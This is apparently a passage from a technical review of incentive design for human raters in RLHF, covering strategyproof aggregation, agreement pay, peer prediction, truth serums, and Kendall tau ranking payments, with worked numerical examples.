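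Dietrich and List prove that when three or more judgments constrain one another in this way, every rule is open to manipulation if it accepts all consistent opinions, always returns a consistent result, treats raters equally and stays neutral between two competing sets of judgments. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) proves a similar impossibility for whole rankings of four or more alternatives.

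### Strategyproof RLHF

A label on one response changes a reward model's predictions for similar responses, so *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the trained model as a whole. In its setup, k raters each compare n pairs of outputs. Each rater values an output by a weighted sum of known features, and their choices follow those values with some noise. A strategic rater labels the pairs as if their own weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model they like better by doing this, whatever the others report. It is approximately strategyproof if the possible gain is below some small amount. The developer wants the model with the highest average value to the raters.

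Their simplest example has two raters and two features, which we can call accuracy and friendliness. The first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about friendliness. The developer chooses between style A, which scores 0.5 on both, and style B, which scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, real value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, real value | 0.5 | 0 |
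| Total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike friendliness | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Style A wins if both raters are truthful. If the first rater favors unfriendly answers in the comparisons, style B wins and that rater's real value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The raters only chose between outputs, so moving from grades to comparisons doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

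One strategic rater among k can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which the other raters strongly favor one output, while the strategic rater slightly favors another that scores very high on a feature nobody cares about. By pretending to care strongly about that feature, the strategic rater gets their preferred output chosen and destroys almost all of the value the group could have had. This is a worst case for one research method. It also requires the false report to be as strong as the other raters' real preferences combined, so a developer could rule out this exact attack by limiting every rater to the same strength of preference.

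However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible value. With five raters, that is a fifth. Their proof turns each training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting. According to that theorem and its extension to rules that use chance, a strategyproof rule must always follow one fixed voter, always choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Following one rater works very badly when all the others rank that rater's favorite last and agree on an option the rater places second. The median is exempt from the theorem on a single scale only because single-peaked preferences rule out most of the ways voters might disagree.

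Kleine Buening and colleagues add a similar restriction to escape it for a trained model. They assume that training can raise or lower the model's average score on each feature without affecting the others, so the achievable combinations of scores form a box. Each feature then becomes a separate vote on whether to raise or lower that score, and the proof by cases applies to each vote.

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs algorithm first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each rater's weights, which is the set of weights that makes that rater's observed comparisons most probable. It then surrounds each estimate with a range of plausible values. For every combination of values in those ranges, it takes the raters' median weight for each feature. It scores each possible model by the least favorable of these medians and selects the model with the best score. This protects the developer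 from relying on weights that the data barely support.

The algorithm is exactly strategyproof when the reported weights are known perfectly. With finite data, estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, so a rater may gain a little by misreporting. The possible gain scales with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The gain also depends on how well the rater's comparisons cover the range of models that training might produce.

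The bound on the shortfall from the best possible model has two parts, proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). More raters reduce the first but increase the second, unless the number of comparisons per rater grows faster than the square of the number of raters. Large datasets have far fewer comparisons per rater than this requires. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average rater labeled at most about 32 pairs. Ignoring constants, each rater would have to label more than 40 million for the second part to fall below 1. The bound may be pessimistic, and it is smaller for a small panel of experts who each label thousands of pairs. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a crowd of occasional raters.

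### Strength of feeling and small panels

The first part of that bound shrinks to zero as raters are added only if their median weight approaches their mean weight, as it does when preferences are symmetric around the mean. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −1, and 40% value it highly, with a weight of 4. The mean is +1 and the median is −1. Training on the median then steers the model away from a feature that is good for the group on average, and adding raters doesn't correct this.

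The oldest complaint about the median is that it ignores how strongly people feel. If two raters find a medical answer passable and the third, a physician, gives it 0 because it could kill someone, the median is still "passable". A defender can reply that any rule that responds to strength of feeling also rewards raters who fake it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) openly accept this tradeoff in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. One of their strategyproof rules reduces each rater's preferences to a vote for one side or the other on every question the model will face. Another picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences, which gives nobody a reason to lie but leaves the model's behavior to chance.

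Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, try to preserve how strongly raters hold their opinions by charging them for their influence on the result. Raters divide 100% between two answers according to how much they favor each, and the developer chooses the result with the smallest total distance from these reports. Each rater then pays for the loss they cause the others. This loss is the others' total distance from the chosen result minus the smallest total distance they could have had without this rater. The method adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory.

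The ratings 6, 6 and 3 show why this works. Let the loss be the squared distance, so that the chosen result is the mean, and let each unit of loss be worth $1 to every rater. If the third rater reports 3, the mean is 5, so they lose $4 and the others lose $1 each. The others would have lost nothing without the third rater, so the charge is $2 and the third rater's total cost is $6. If the third rater reports 0, the mean is 4 and their own loss falls to $1, but the others now lose $4 each. The charge rises to $8 and the total to $9. Because the charge makes the rater bear everyone's losses, they do best by reporting truthfully, which minimizes the group's total loss.

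Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose such charges as a tax, or that a large AI company could build them into raters' pay. Even then, the charge falls most heavily on dissenters. The third rater owes $2 for a truthful report, while each of the others owes 50 cents. The developer also has to know how much money closeness is worth to raters. If the third rater values it at $10 per unit instead of $1, reporting 0 costs them $18 in all and reporting 3 costs $42, so exaggerating is again the better choice. Raters with unusually firm views are the most likely to exaggerate, and the developer is also most likely to set the charge too low for them.

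The median is also coarse when few people rate each item. On a five-point scale, grades of 1, 4 and 4 have the same median as grades of 4, 4 and 5. The result also depends heavily on who rates the item. For a yes-or-no question, the median is the majority verdict, and Ghafouri and colleagues, who drew only five raters per prompt, found that majority verdicts on harmfulness changed with the choice of raters.

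Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes steadily more accurate as the number of raters grows, provided their errors are independent and each rater has less than a 50% chance of grading too high and less than a 50% chance of grading too low. If each rater has a 50% chance of giving the right grade and a 25% chance of erring in each direction, the median is right about 69% of the time with three raters and 79% with five. Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic, and adding raters would not remove a bias that most of them share.

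### When raters want to be the median

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, seem to contradict all of this by proving that a median scheme is not truthful. In their model, raters work over many rounds and state, for each pair of responses, the probability that the first is better. The developer takes the median of these numbers. Hao and Duan find that in equilibrium all raters report the same number, which could be anything and need not match any rater's belief.

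The two results differ because the raters have different goals. Hao and Duan introduce their raters as people who want to pull the result toward their own preference, but in the formal model these raters maximize their cumulative weight, meaning how much their own reports count over all rounds. Under a median rule, only the middle report counts. In the earlier example, one rater believes in 3 while the others report 6. Reporting 6 does not help this rater get a result near 3, but it gives them a chance that the developer will use their report, which they would not have if they reported 3. Moulin's theorem covers only raters who want a result near their own preference, so both results can be correct.

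Hao and Duan propose a weighted average instead. After each round, the developer observes which response users actually preferred and cuts each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of their report. This scoring rule rewards raters with influence instead of money, and raters keep the most influence by reporting the probability they actually believe. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, the scheme's average error approached that of the best single rater over time, while the errors of the plain mean and the median did not. However, the scheme needs an observed outcome for each comparison. It also brings back the incentive to exaggerate for raters who mainly want this round's result near their own view, since they can exaggerate now and accept a lower weight later.

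Which goal is more realistic depends on how the developer treats raters. A volunteer with political convictions probably resembles the raters in Moulin's theorem. A contractor whose vendor removes people for disagreeing too often with colleagues has good reason to aim for the middle, even if the developer combines the grades by a strategyproof rule.

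## Paying raters to agree, and why grades bunch in the middle

Agreement pay is any payment that rises as a rater's report comes closer to other raters' reports. A vendor that drops raters for disagreeing with their colleagues is already using a crude form of it. Agreement pay doesn't require a specialist or a known answer, so it works for a short story as well as for a tax question. Raters can understand it immediately. It also seems to reward care, because two people who read an answer closely should agree more often than two people who guess.

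The weakness is that pay now depends on a colleague's grade, whereas under a scoring rule it depended on a specialist's. When pay falls with distance from the colleague's grade, the rater's best report is still a median, but of the grades they expect a colleague to enter.

### How the ends of the scale empty out

A simple hypothetical model shows how much this matters. Output quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each rater forms an impression x, which equals the true quality plus an independent normal error with variance 1. The guidelines turn impressions into five grades with cut-offs at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so an impression above 1.5 deserves a 5. Each rater earns $4 per item, minus $1 for each grade by which their report differs from that of one randomly chosen peer.

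A rater with an impression of 2 should enter 5 under the guidelines. Half of the variation in impressions is error, so the rater should expect a peer's impression to be around half their own, or 1. If peers follow the guidelines, the chances that a peer enters 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 are about 2%, 9%, 23%, 32% and 34%, which makes the median 4. Entering 4 earns the rater $3.19 on average, while entering the honest grade of 5 earns $2.87.

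A 5 is the best report only if x/2 is above 1.5, so x has to be above 3. Other raters can work this out too. Once they save the 5 for impressions above 3, a rater who wants to match them should save it for impressions above 6. Every round of this reasoning doubles all four cut-offs.

| Share of grades | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters follow the guidelines | 14.4% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 21.7% | 14.4% |
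| After one round | 1.7% | 22.3% | 52.0% | 22.3% | 1.7% |
| After two rounds | 0.0% | 7.9% | 84.3% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| After three rounds | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In the end, everyone enters 3 for everything and earns the full $4 without reading anything. Few raters would reason through three rounds, but one round is enough to remove most of the 5s. Raters could also learn the safe grade from their agreement scores or from consensus meetings, which some rating firms hold.

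Grades bunch in the middle here only because the typical output deserves a middle grade. If the average quality were 1 instead of 0, the cut-offs would move away from 1 and everyone would end up entering 4. A cut-off exactly at the average doesn't move, because doubling its distance from the average still gives zero. This matters for scales without a tie, such as NVIDIA's six labels. If the two responses are equally good on average, the model predicts that raters will end up using only the two "slightly better" labels but will still pick the response they prefer. This wouldn't affect a reward model that learns only which response won, but one that trains on strength of preference would have no differences in strength to learn from.

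### When the truth is also the safest guess

Paying raters only when their answers match exactly can still make truthful reporting an equilibrium. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that this holds if raters' opinions are self-dominating, meaning that a rater who holds an opinion believes a peer is more likely to hold it than any other opinion. They call the condition almost necessary, because a rater who thinks a peer is more likely to give a different answer can expect to earn more by giving that answer.

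The five-grade model narrowly fails this test. A rater who knows only that their own impression falls in grade 4 should estimate a 29.3% chance that a peer's grade is 3 and a 29.0% chance that it is 4.

Self-dominance is easier to satisfy with a few clearly separated categories. Suppose pieces of AI-written code are unusable, fixable or ready to use, in equal numbers, and each rater identifies the right category 80% of the time and picks each wrong one 10% of the time. A rater who judges a piece unusable should then expect a peer to agree 66% of the time. Because this is more than half, "unusable" is both the peer's most likely answer and the median, so exact-match pay and distance pay both give the rater a reason to report truthfully.

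The same raters have a reason to lie if 90% of the code is ready to use and 5% falls in each of the other categories. A rater who judges a piece unusable should then expect a peer to call it ready with probability 0.57 and unusable with probability 0.31. Paying for agreement rewards this rater for approving code they believe doesn't work. This incentive is especially harmful in safety ratings, where serious faults are rare and the purpose is to find them.

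Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, make the same point about a reviewer who expects colleagues to accept nearly every conference paper. They argue that self-dominance is much more plausible when raters are paid to agree on which of two items is better. They also warn that payment schemes can fail when raters know more than the scale lets them report. A rater whose impression falls just above a cut-off knows that a peer's may well fall below it, even if most raters with the same grade could expect agreement. When raters with coarse grades are paid for exact matches, truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium only if each grade is the best guess of a peer's grade for every impression it covers. This is most plausible when few outputs lie near a boundary.

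### Rewarding a report for what it predicts

The main advantage of agreement pay is that it needs no known answer. Economists have tried to keep that advantage without rewarding raters for giving the popular answer. Such schemes are called peer prediction, a name that comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005). The paper's main example is easy to adapt to AI responses.

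Half of the responses are strong and half are weak. Raters find a strong response good 85% of the time and a weak one good 45% of the time, so they find 65% of all responses good. A rater who finds a response bad should suspect that it is weak, but there is still a 54% chance that a peer will find it good. A rater paid to match the peer's report would therefore report "good".

Miller and colleagues instead treat the report as a forecast. The rater says only "good" or "bad". The developer calculates what that report implies about a peer's report and scores the implied forecast against what the peer actually enters. "Bad" implies a 54% chance that the peer says "good", and "good" implies a 71% chance. One suitable scoring rule is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A rater who found the response bad then expects a score of

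0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

from reporting "bad", and

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

from reporting "good". Honesty is better because it leads the developer to the forecast that the rater actually believes. The forecast already takes account of how common good ratings are, so the rater has no reason to adjust the report for that.

At $10 per point, plus a fixed fee to keep pay positive, honesty is worth a little over 60 cents per item to the rater in this example. Miller and colleagues note that higher stakes can also outweigh a rater's outside interest in the result, which would help with raters who exaggerate to influence a model. But if exaggerating were worth $5 to a rater, the developer would have to raise the pay per point about eightfold.

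The method is demanding because the developer must know the three numbers in the example (50%, 85% and 45%) or estimate them from past ratings. Extending it to scales with several grades is also hard. Miller and colleagues prove that it can work for any number of grades if there are only two types of item, good and bad, and a higher impression always makes "good" more likely. Each grade then covers an equal range of probabilities that the item is good, so a 4 on a five-point scale would mean 60% to 80%. They left open whether truthful coarse grades are possible with more than two types.

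### Answers that are more common than predicted

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know these numbers. Each rater gives their own answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual frequency and the geometric mean of its predicted frequencies, so raters earn more for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

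With many raters, the scores in the example come out as follows.

| | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response, "good" | 85% | 68% | +0.22 |
| Strong response, "bad" | 15% | 31% | −0.73 |
| Weak response, "good" | 45% | 61% | −0.30 |
| Weak response, "bad" | 55% | 37% | +0.38 |

A rater who finds the response bad should put the probability that it is weak at 0.79. Answering "bad" then has an expected score of +0.15 and answering "good" has one of −0.19, even though this rater still expects most people to say "good". The scheme works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it think it is, so a rater with an unusual opinion should expect everyone else to underestimate how common it is.

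Asking raters for a prediction on every item adds a lot of work. *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, by Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, reduces that work with a simpler relative of the truth serum, illustrated with a 1-to-5 product rating. A rater's score combines the accuracy of their own prediction with the average accuracy of everyone else who gave the same rating. A rater who thinks the product is a 2 expects the others who entered 2 to make predictions like their own, and therefore expects those predictions to score well. In a large group, most raters can skip the prediction and be scored only on the average accuracy of the others who gave the same rating.

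Choice-matching is poorly suited to rating AI outputs, however. Its assumptions require at least two more raters than there are grades, so a five-point scale would need at least seven people per item, while the NVIDIA preference collections used three to five. It also pays nothing unless other raters have used every grade at least once, and if an answer is obviously excellent, there may be no rater who would honestly give it a 1.

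### Two payments that use many items

When raters grade many items, the developer can measure how common each answer is instead of asking raters to predict it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe two methods that do this. One, peer truth serum, pays a rater for matching another rater's answer and divides the payment by how common that answer is. In the example, matching on "good" pays 1/0.65, or about $1.54, and matching on "bad" pays 1/0.35, or about $2.86. A rater who finds a response bad sees a 46% chance that the other rater will say "bad" and a 54% chance of "good". That rater expects to earn about $1.32 (0.46 × $2.86) by reporting "bad" and about $0.83 (0.54 × $1.54) by reporting "good".

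Correlated agreement subtracts the agreement that would happen by chance. A rater gains a point if their report on an item matches a peer's, and loses a point if it matches a peer's report on a different, randomly chosen item. A rater who finds a response bad and reports "bad" matches the peer on that item with probability 0.46 and on an unrelated item with probability 0.35, for an expected score of 0.46 − 0.35 = +0.11. Reporting "good" instead gives 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11. A rater who reports "good" for everything has an expected score of 0.65 − 0.65 = 0.

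| For a rater who found the response bad | Reports "bad" | Reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for each match | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Peer prediction (logarithmic score) | −0.69 | −0.75 |
| Bayesian truth serum | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| Correlated agreement | +0.11 | −0.11 |

With two possible answers, every alternative to plain agreement pay makes honesty the better choice, but this is harder to achieve with five grades. Correlated agreement then treats two grades as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than they would by chance. In the model of normally distributed quality, each grade therefore agrees with itself and its immediate neighbors. The next table shows when a rater in that model should enter 5 if all other raters follow the guidelines.

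| Payment | Impression needed for a 5 | Share of 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 1.50 | 14.4% |
| Distance from a peer | 3.00 | 1.7% |
| Exact match with a peer | 1.83 | 9.8% |
| Correlated agreement | 1.32 | 17.5% |
| Peer truth serum | 0.85 | 27.5% |

Peer truth serum replaces compression with exaggeration. It pays so much for matching on a rare grade that raters who consider a response a strong 4 can expect to earn more by entering 5. Its guarantee holds only if a peer is most likely to enter 4 when the rater's own honest grade is 4. That condition fails in the model, where the chance that a peer enters 4 is 29% if the rater's honest grade is 4 but 31% if it is 5. Correlated agreement produces grades closest to the guidelines, but they still differ because the method assumes that raters know nothing beyond their grade.

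These figures come from one model and one round of responses, so the exact sizes don't carry over to real projects. But they suggest that a developer who adopts one of these payments for a five-point scale should check which way it distorts ratings before assuming the old distortion is gone.

### Payments that favor truth at every level

Like scoring rules, these schemes make honesty best on average, but raters may not care about their average payment. A vendor may pay a bonus to the top tenth of raters or drop everyone below a threshold. Peer truth serum then gives some raters a reason to cheat. In the two-answer example, an honest rater gets the highest payment, $2.86, on about 16% of items, while a rater who always reports "bad" gets it on 35%. Always reporting "bad" earns less on average, but it is better for a rater who needs a very high score on a few items.

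Correlated agreement has the opposite problem. With two scored items, a rater gets the lowest possible score only by rating one item "good" and the other "bad" and disagreeing with the peer on both. A rater who mainly wants to avoid that score can do so by giving both items the same rating.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard called stochastically dominant truthfulness. If a rater's peers are honest, honesty must give the rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, including a rater who cares only about passing a threshold.

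A developer can meet this standard with a lottery like the one for risk-averse raters, in which the final score sets the chance of winning a single prize. But a single prize loses most of the information about how carefully someone worked. For exact-match scores on 100 items, it makes the payment a tenth as sensitive to effort, relative to luck. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recover some of the loss by splitting the items into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results. In a test based on tweets with four sentiment labels, correlated agreement still kept only about a quarter of its original sensitivity.

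Another proposed method, enforced agreement, does better but works mainly for two answers. The developer decides in advance how many "good" and "bad" reports each rater will have. If a rater submits too many of one, the developer flips randomly chosen reports to the other and then pays for simple matches between raters, so overusing the popular answer no longer helps. In simulations with 50 raters and 500 tasks, enforced agreement combined with tournament prizes got a given level of effort from raters for the smallest total payment. With three grades, enforced agreement meets the stricter standard only under very special conditions, so it doesn't offer a ready solution for a five-point scale.

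### Collusion and shared beliefs

Under all of these guarantees, honesty is a rater's best choice if the other raters are honest. The guarantees don't rule out equilibria with worse ratings, and some of those pay raters more. Under the logarithmic scoring in the example, honest raters average −0.63. If all raters report "good" without reading, each scores −0.34, and no one can gain by being the only honest rater. Under peer truth serum with fixed frequencies, raters who all report "bad" earn $2.86 per item, while honest raters average $1.18.

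Correlated agreement resists this kind of collusion, because a constant answer scores zero and honest raters average +0.08. But raters can also coordinate on a feature that varies between items. Suppose half of the responses are long and every rater calls the long ones good and the short ones bad. Raters then always match on the same item and match on unrelated items half the time, so they average +0.50, about six times the honest average. The theory excludes this possibility by assuming that raters have in common only what they learn about quality from reading the responses.

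Raters also have to believe that honesty earns them more. Miller and colleagues point out that raters don't need to do any calculations if they trust the developer to do them correctly, and cite an experiment in which training and feedback taught people that telling the truth paid best under a scoring rule. But "you earn more when your answer is more common than people predicted" is much harder to explain than "you earn more when you agree", and a rater who doesn't follow the explanation may just try to match other raters.

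Most of these schemes also assume that raters share background beliefs about how quality and opinions are distributed. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call this the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They apply the method to AI models instead of people, scoring each model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. They prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, as long as the pool is large and representative. That condition may be realistic for AI models, which are easy to query many times, but it poorly describes three raters looking at one response.

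### Raters who ask the same AI model

Raters can coordinate much better by using an AI model than by going by response length, and they don't have to talk to one another. If two raters paste the same pair of responses into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, they will usually agree. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on the platform Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarizing task. Software that looks for AI-written text can't detect this in ratings, because a grade of 4 looks the same whether a person or a model chose it.

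Their solution is to pay only for agreement that the AI's answer doesn't explain. The developer has a model label the items, then groups them by label. Correlated agreement runs as before, except that the unrelated item must come from the same group. Among items the AI labeled "A clearly better", for instance, the developer compares how often raters agree on the same item with how often their answers match on two different items. Raters who copy the AI give nearly the same answer throughout the group, so they agree about as often on unrelated items as on the same one, and their score is close to zero. Raters who read the responses can still agree about which items in the group are exceptions.

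The method can detect simple copying only if two human raters agree with each other, beyond what the AI label predicts, more than two copiers do or a copier and a human do. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that it generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers. Without the correction for the AI label, GPT-4's preference labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other, so ordinary correlated agreement could have paid copiers more than experts. But labels from separate runs of the same model remained related after the correction. The method therefore does not reliably protect against raters who form their own opinion and then blend it with the AI's.

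They then added simulated cheaters to real datasets. One dataset had 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, each labeled on a scale from 0 to 4 by two ordinary raters and two experts. The others came from 3,459 social media comments, each checked by five workers for hateful, offensive or toxic content. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the raters. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures in parentheses are the 10th percentile across trials.

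| | Exact agreement | Correlated agreement | Corrected for AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI preferences | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |
| Toxicity | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Hatefulness | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |

The correction helped most on AI preferences, where the uncorrected methods sometimes ranked cheaters above real raters. On the other tasks, plain correlated agreement was nearly as good. Having the AI label half of the items was usually enough to beat the uncorrected version. Older statistical methods often did better when the only cheaters were raters who guessed or repeated one label, so the correction is mainly useful when a developer suspects copying.

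The test probably understates the method's accuracy, because some of the original raters may have been cheating too. But it was also easier than real use, because the simulated copiers all used GPT-4 and copied it on every item, and the developer used GPT-4 as well. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't know which model raters use should compute the score with several candidate models and keep the lowest. Nobody in the study was paid according to the score, so the study shows that the score can identify copiers, but not that basing pay on it would make them stop copying.

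The correction can also leave honest raters unrewarded. Someone who reads every response and happens to reach the AI's verdict each time scores about zero, just like someone who copies the AI. The better AI models become at predicting human judgments, the more honest raters will be in this position, and the less agreement the developer will have left to reward.

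## Asking raters for an order instead of grades

Raters paid for agreement stop using the ends of a five-point scale because they expect a peer's impression to be less extreme than their own. In the previous section's model, a rater whose impressions of two outputs are 2 and 1.2 should grade them 5 and 4 under the guidelines. The rater expects a peer's impressions to be around 1 and 0.6, which both correspond to a grade of 4. But the expected impressions are in the same order as the rater's own, and there is a 59% chance that a peer will prefer the first output. If the developer pays for agreement on which output is better, this rater should report their real preference.

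That is the main argument for the fourth view, that developers should ask raters to order outputs instead of grading them. Ordering also works in the example where 90% of AI-written code was ready to use. There, a rater who judged a piece unusable could earn more by calling it ready, because most peers would. If the rater instead compares that piece with one they judged ready, a peer has a 37% chance of putting the second piece in the better category and a 13% chance of putting the first there. If peers who see no difference flip a coin, a rater who ranks the second piece higher can expect a peer to agree 62% of the time. The high share of good code raises a peer's opinion of both pieces, so it no longer makes one answer more likely to match the peer's.

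Grades also depend on cut-offs, which drift when raters are paid for agreeing with each other. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that with normally distributed impressions, even a cut-off at the average is unstable, because any small shift gives raters a reason to shift it further. The boundary between "A is better" and "B is better" does not drift if raters have no shared reason to favor one of the outputs before reading them.

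### The Kendall tau payment

Chen and colleagues argued that self-dominance is more plausible for comparisons, and they use this idea to design a payment for whole rankings. Each rater ranks a set of outputs. For every pair, the rater gains a point if a peer put the two in the same order and loses a point otherwise. The payment is named after the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs on which two rankings disagree.

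With three outputs there are three pairs. If the rater's order is A, B, C and the peer's is A, C, B, they agree that A beats B and that A beats C, but disagree about B and C. The score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Whether a rater earns more by being honest depends on what they expect from the peer. In the Mallows model, each rater perceives a noisy version of a true order. Each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies a version's probability by a constant factor, say one half. If all six true orders are equally likely at first, a rater who perceives A, B, C should expect a peer to perceive the same order with probability 24%. The probability is 38% that the peer's order differs on one pair, 27% on two pairs, and 11% on all three. The table shows what each report earns when the peer is honest.

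| Report | Average score | Chance of +3 | Chance of +1 or more | Chance of −1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | −0.50 | 11% | 38% | 76% |
| B, C, A | −0.24 | 14% | 44% | 81% |
| B, A, C | +0.24 | 19% | 56% | 86% |
| A, B, C (honest) | +0.50 | 24% | 62% | 89% |

### What raters have to believe

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is best under three conditions. First, before anyone reads the outputs, each is equally likely to be good. Second, a rater's errors don't depend on how the outputs are labeled. Third, for any two outputs, a rater is more likely to form impressions that match their true order than to form the same impressions swapped, whatever the rater thinks of the remaining outputs. Under these conditions, a rater with even a slight preference between two outputs should think a peer more likely to agree than to disagree.

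The Mallows and Thurstone models both meet these conditions. In the Thurstone model, each output has a true quality, and each rater perceives it with a normally distributed error, as in the five-grade model. Some raters may be more accurate than others.

The third condition can fail if raters occasionally make enormous errors. Chen and colleagues give an example with Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails. Two items have true costs of 0 and 2, where lower is better. A rater is only 88% as likely to perceive these costs as −5 and −4, the right order, as to perceive them as −4 and −5, the wrong order. Whenever the condition fails, Chen and colleagues can construct a case in which no fixed payment that rewards a rater for matching a perfectly informed peer makes honesty an equilibrium.

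The first condition may be the most likely to fail in practice. Suppose a rater recognizes one answer's style as that of a stronger model and expects peers to favor that answer, but finds the other slightly better. Paying for agreement again gives the rater a reason to hide that preference.

### Correcting a false ranking step by step

The proof moves through rankings as the table does from top to bottom. It starts with any false ranking and corrects it by bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps two neighboring outputs that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison because the two outputs are next to each other. Suppose the developer adds up the rater's scores against all peers, and d more peers agree than disagree with the rater's real opinion of that pair. The swap then raises the total by 2d, or lowers it if d is negative.

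Chen and colleagues hold the peers' impressions fixed except for which of the two outputs each one belongs to. They show that a lead of any size is then at least as likely as a deficit of the same size. Each swap therefore leaves the rater at least as likely to reach any given score, and the last swap produces the honest ranking.

The payment therefore meets the previous section's standard of stochastically dominant truthfulness. In the three-output example, a risk-averse rater who mainly wants to avoid −3 and a rater who needs +3 to earn a bonus should both report A, B, C.

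The guarantee can fail if raters see different subsets of the outputs. Suppose a rater ranks three outputs and each of three peers compares a different pair, but one peer answers almost at random. If the developer adds up the rater's scores against the three peers, a false ranking can have a lower chance of the worst result than an honest one. Chen and colleagues avoid this by scoring each rater against one randomly drawn peer.

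### Shuffling the outputs

The theorem assumes that the other raters are honest. If everyone instead copies the order in which the outputs appear on the screen, everyone earns the maximum without reading anything. Showing each rater the outputs in a different random order prevents this, because raters who copy the order then score zero on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that if raters can't identify outputs by position or label, no joint strategy pays them more than honesty. The only other strategy that pays as much is for everyone to reverse their ranking. A developer could catch that by including one pair of outputs where the better one is obvious.

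Shuffling doesn't stop raters from coordinating on response length or copying the same chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the first kind of problem and give the example of people who rank peer reviews by the authors' institutions instead of by quality. They suggest also rephrasing the responses for each rater, but that would change the style that raters are often supposed to judge.

### Tests on simulated raters and sushi

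Chen and colleagues ran 600 simulated trials in which 25 raters ranked 30 items. Honest rankings had a better distribution of scores than random ones, whether everyone answered at random or only one rater did. They also did better than partly shuffled rankings, a fixed ranking and a complete reversal. Chen and colleagues also tested real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, taking 25 people at a time and treating their answers as honest. The real rankings generally scored higher than altered ones, but not at every point in the distribution.

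They also measured how steeply average pay falls as a rater becomes less accurate, relative to how much pay varies by luck. By this measure, the Kendall tau payment did better than all six alternatives in the Thurstone model and both of those tested in the Mallows model as the number of items grew. In the sushi data, average pay fell as the researchers increased the number of random swaps in one person's ranking from 0 to 45. This is an advantage over the previous section's lottery methods, which lost much of their sensitivity to effort in order to provide a similar guarantee.

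Real raters' rate of agreement falls between the rates in the two simulations. Given the simulations' parameters, two raters agree on about two thirds of pairs in the Thurstone model and about 96% in the Mallows model. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that people agreed on about 81% of pairs of AI outputs when neither called a tie.

A bigger difference is the number of items, because many RLHF projects show raters two responses per prompt, which gives just one comparison. The Kendall tau payment then simply pays raters for agreeing, and a developer needs many prompts to tell a careful rater from a lucky one. No one in these tests was paid according to the score, so the tests show that honest rankings would earn more, but not that the payment would lead people to rank honestly.

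### Tiers are not grades

Ranking 30 outputs is hard work, but Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to tiers. For example, a rater might sort ten outputs into the best two, the next five and the last three. A pair of outputs counts only if the rater and the peer each put the two in different tiers.

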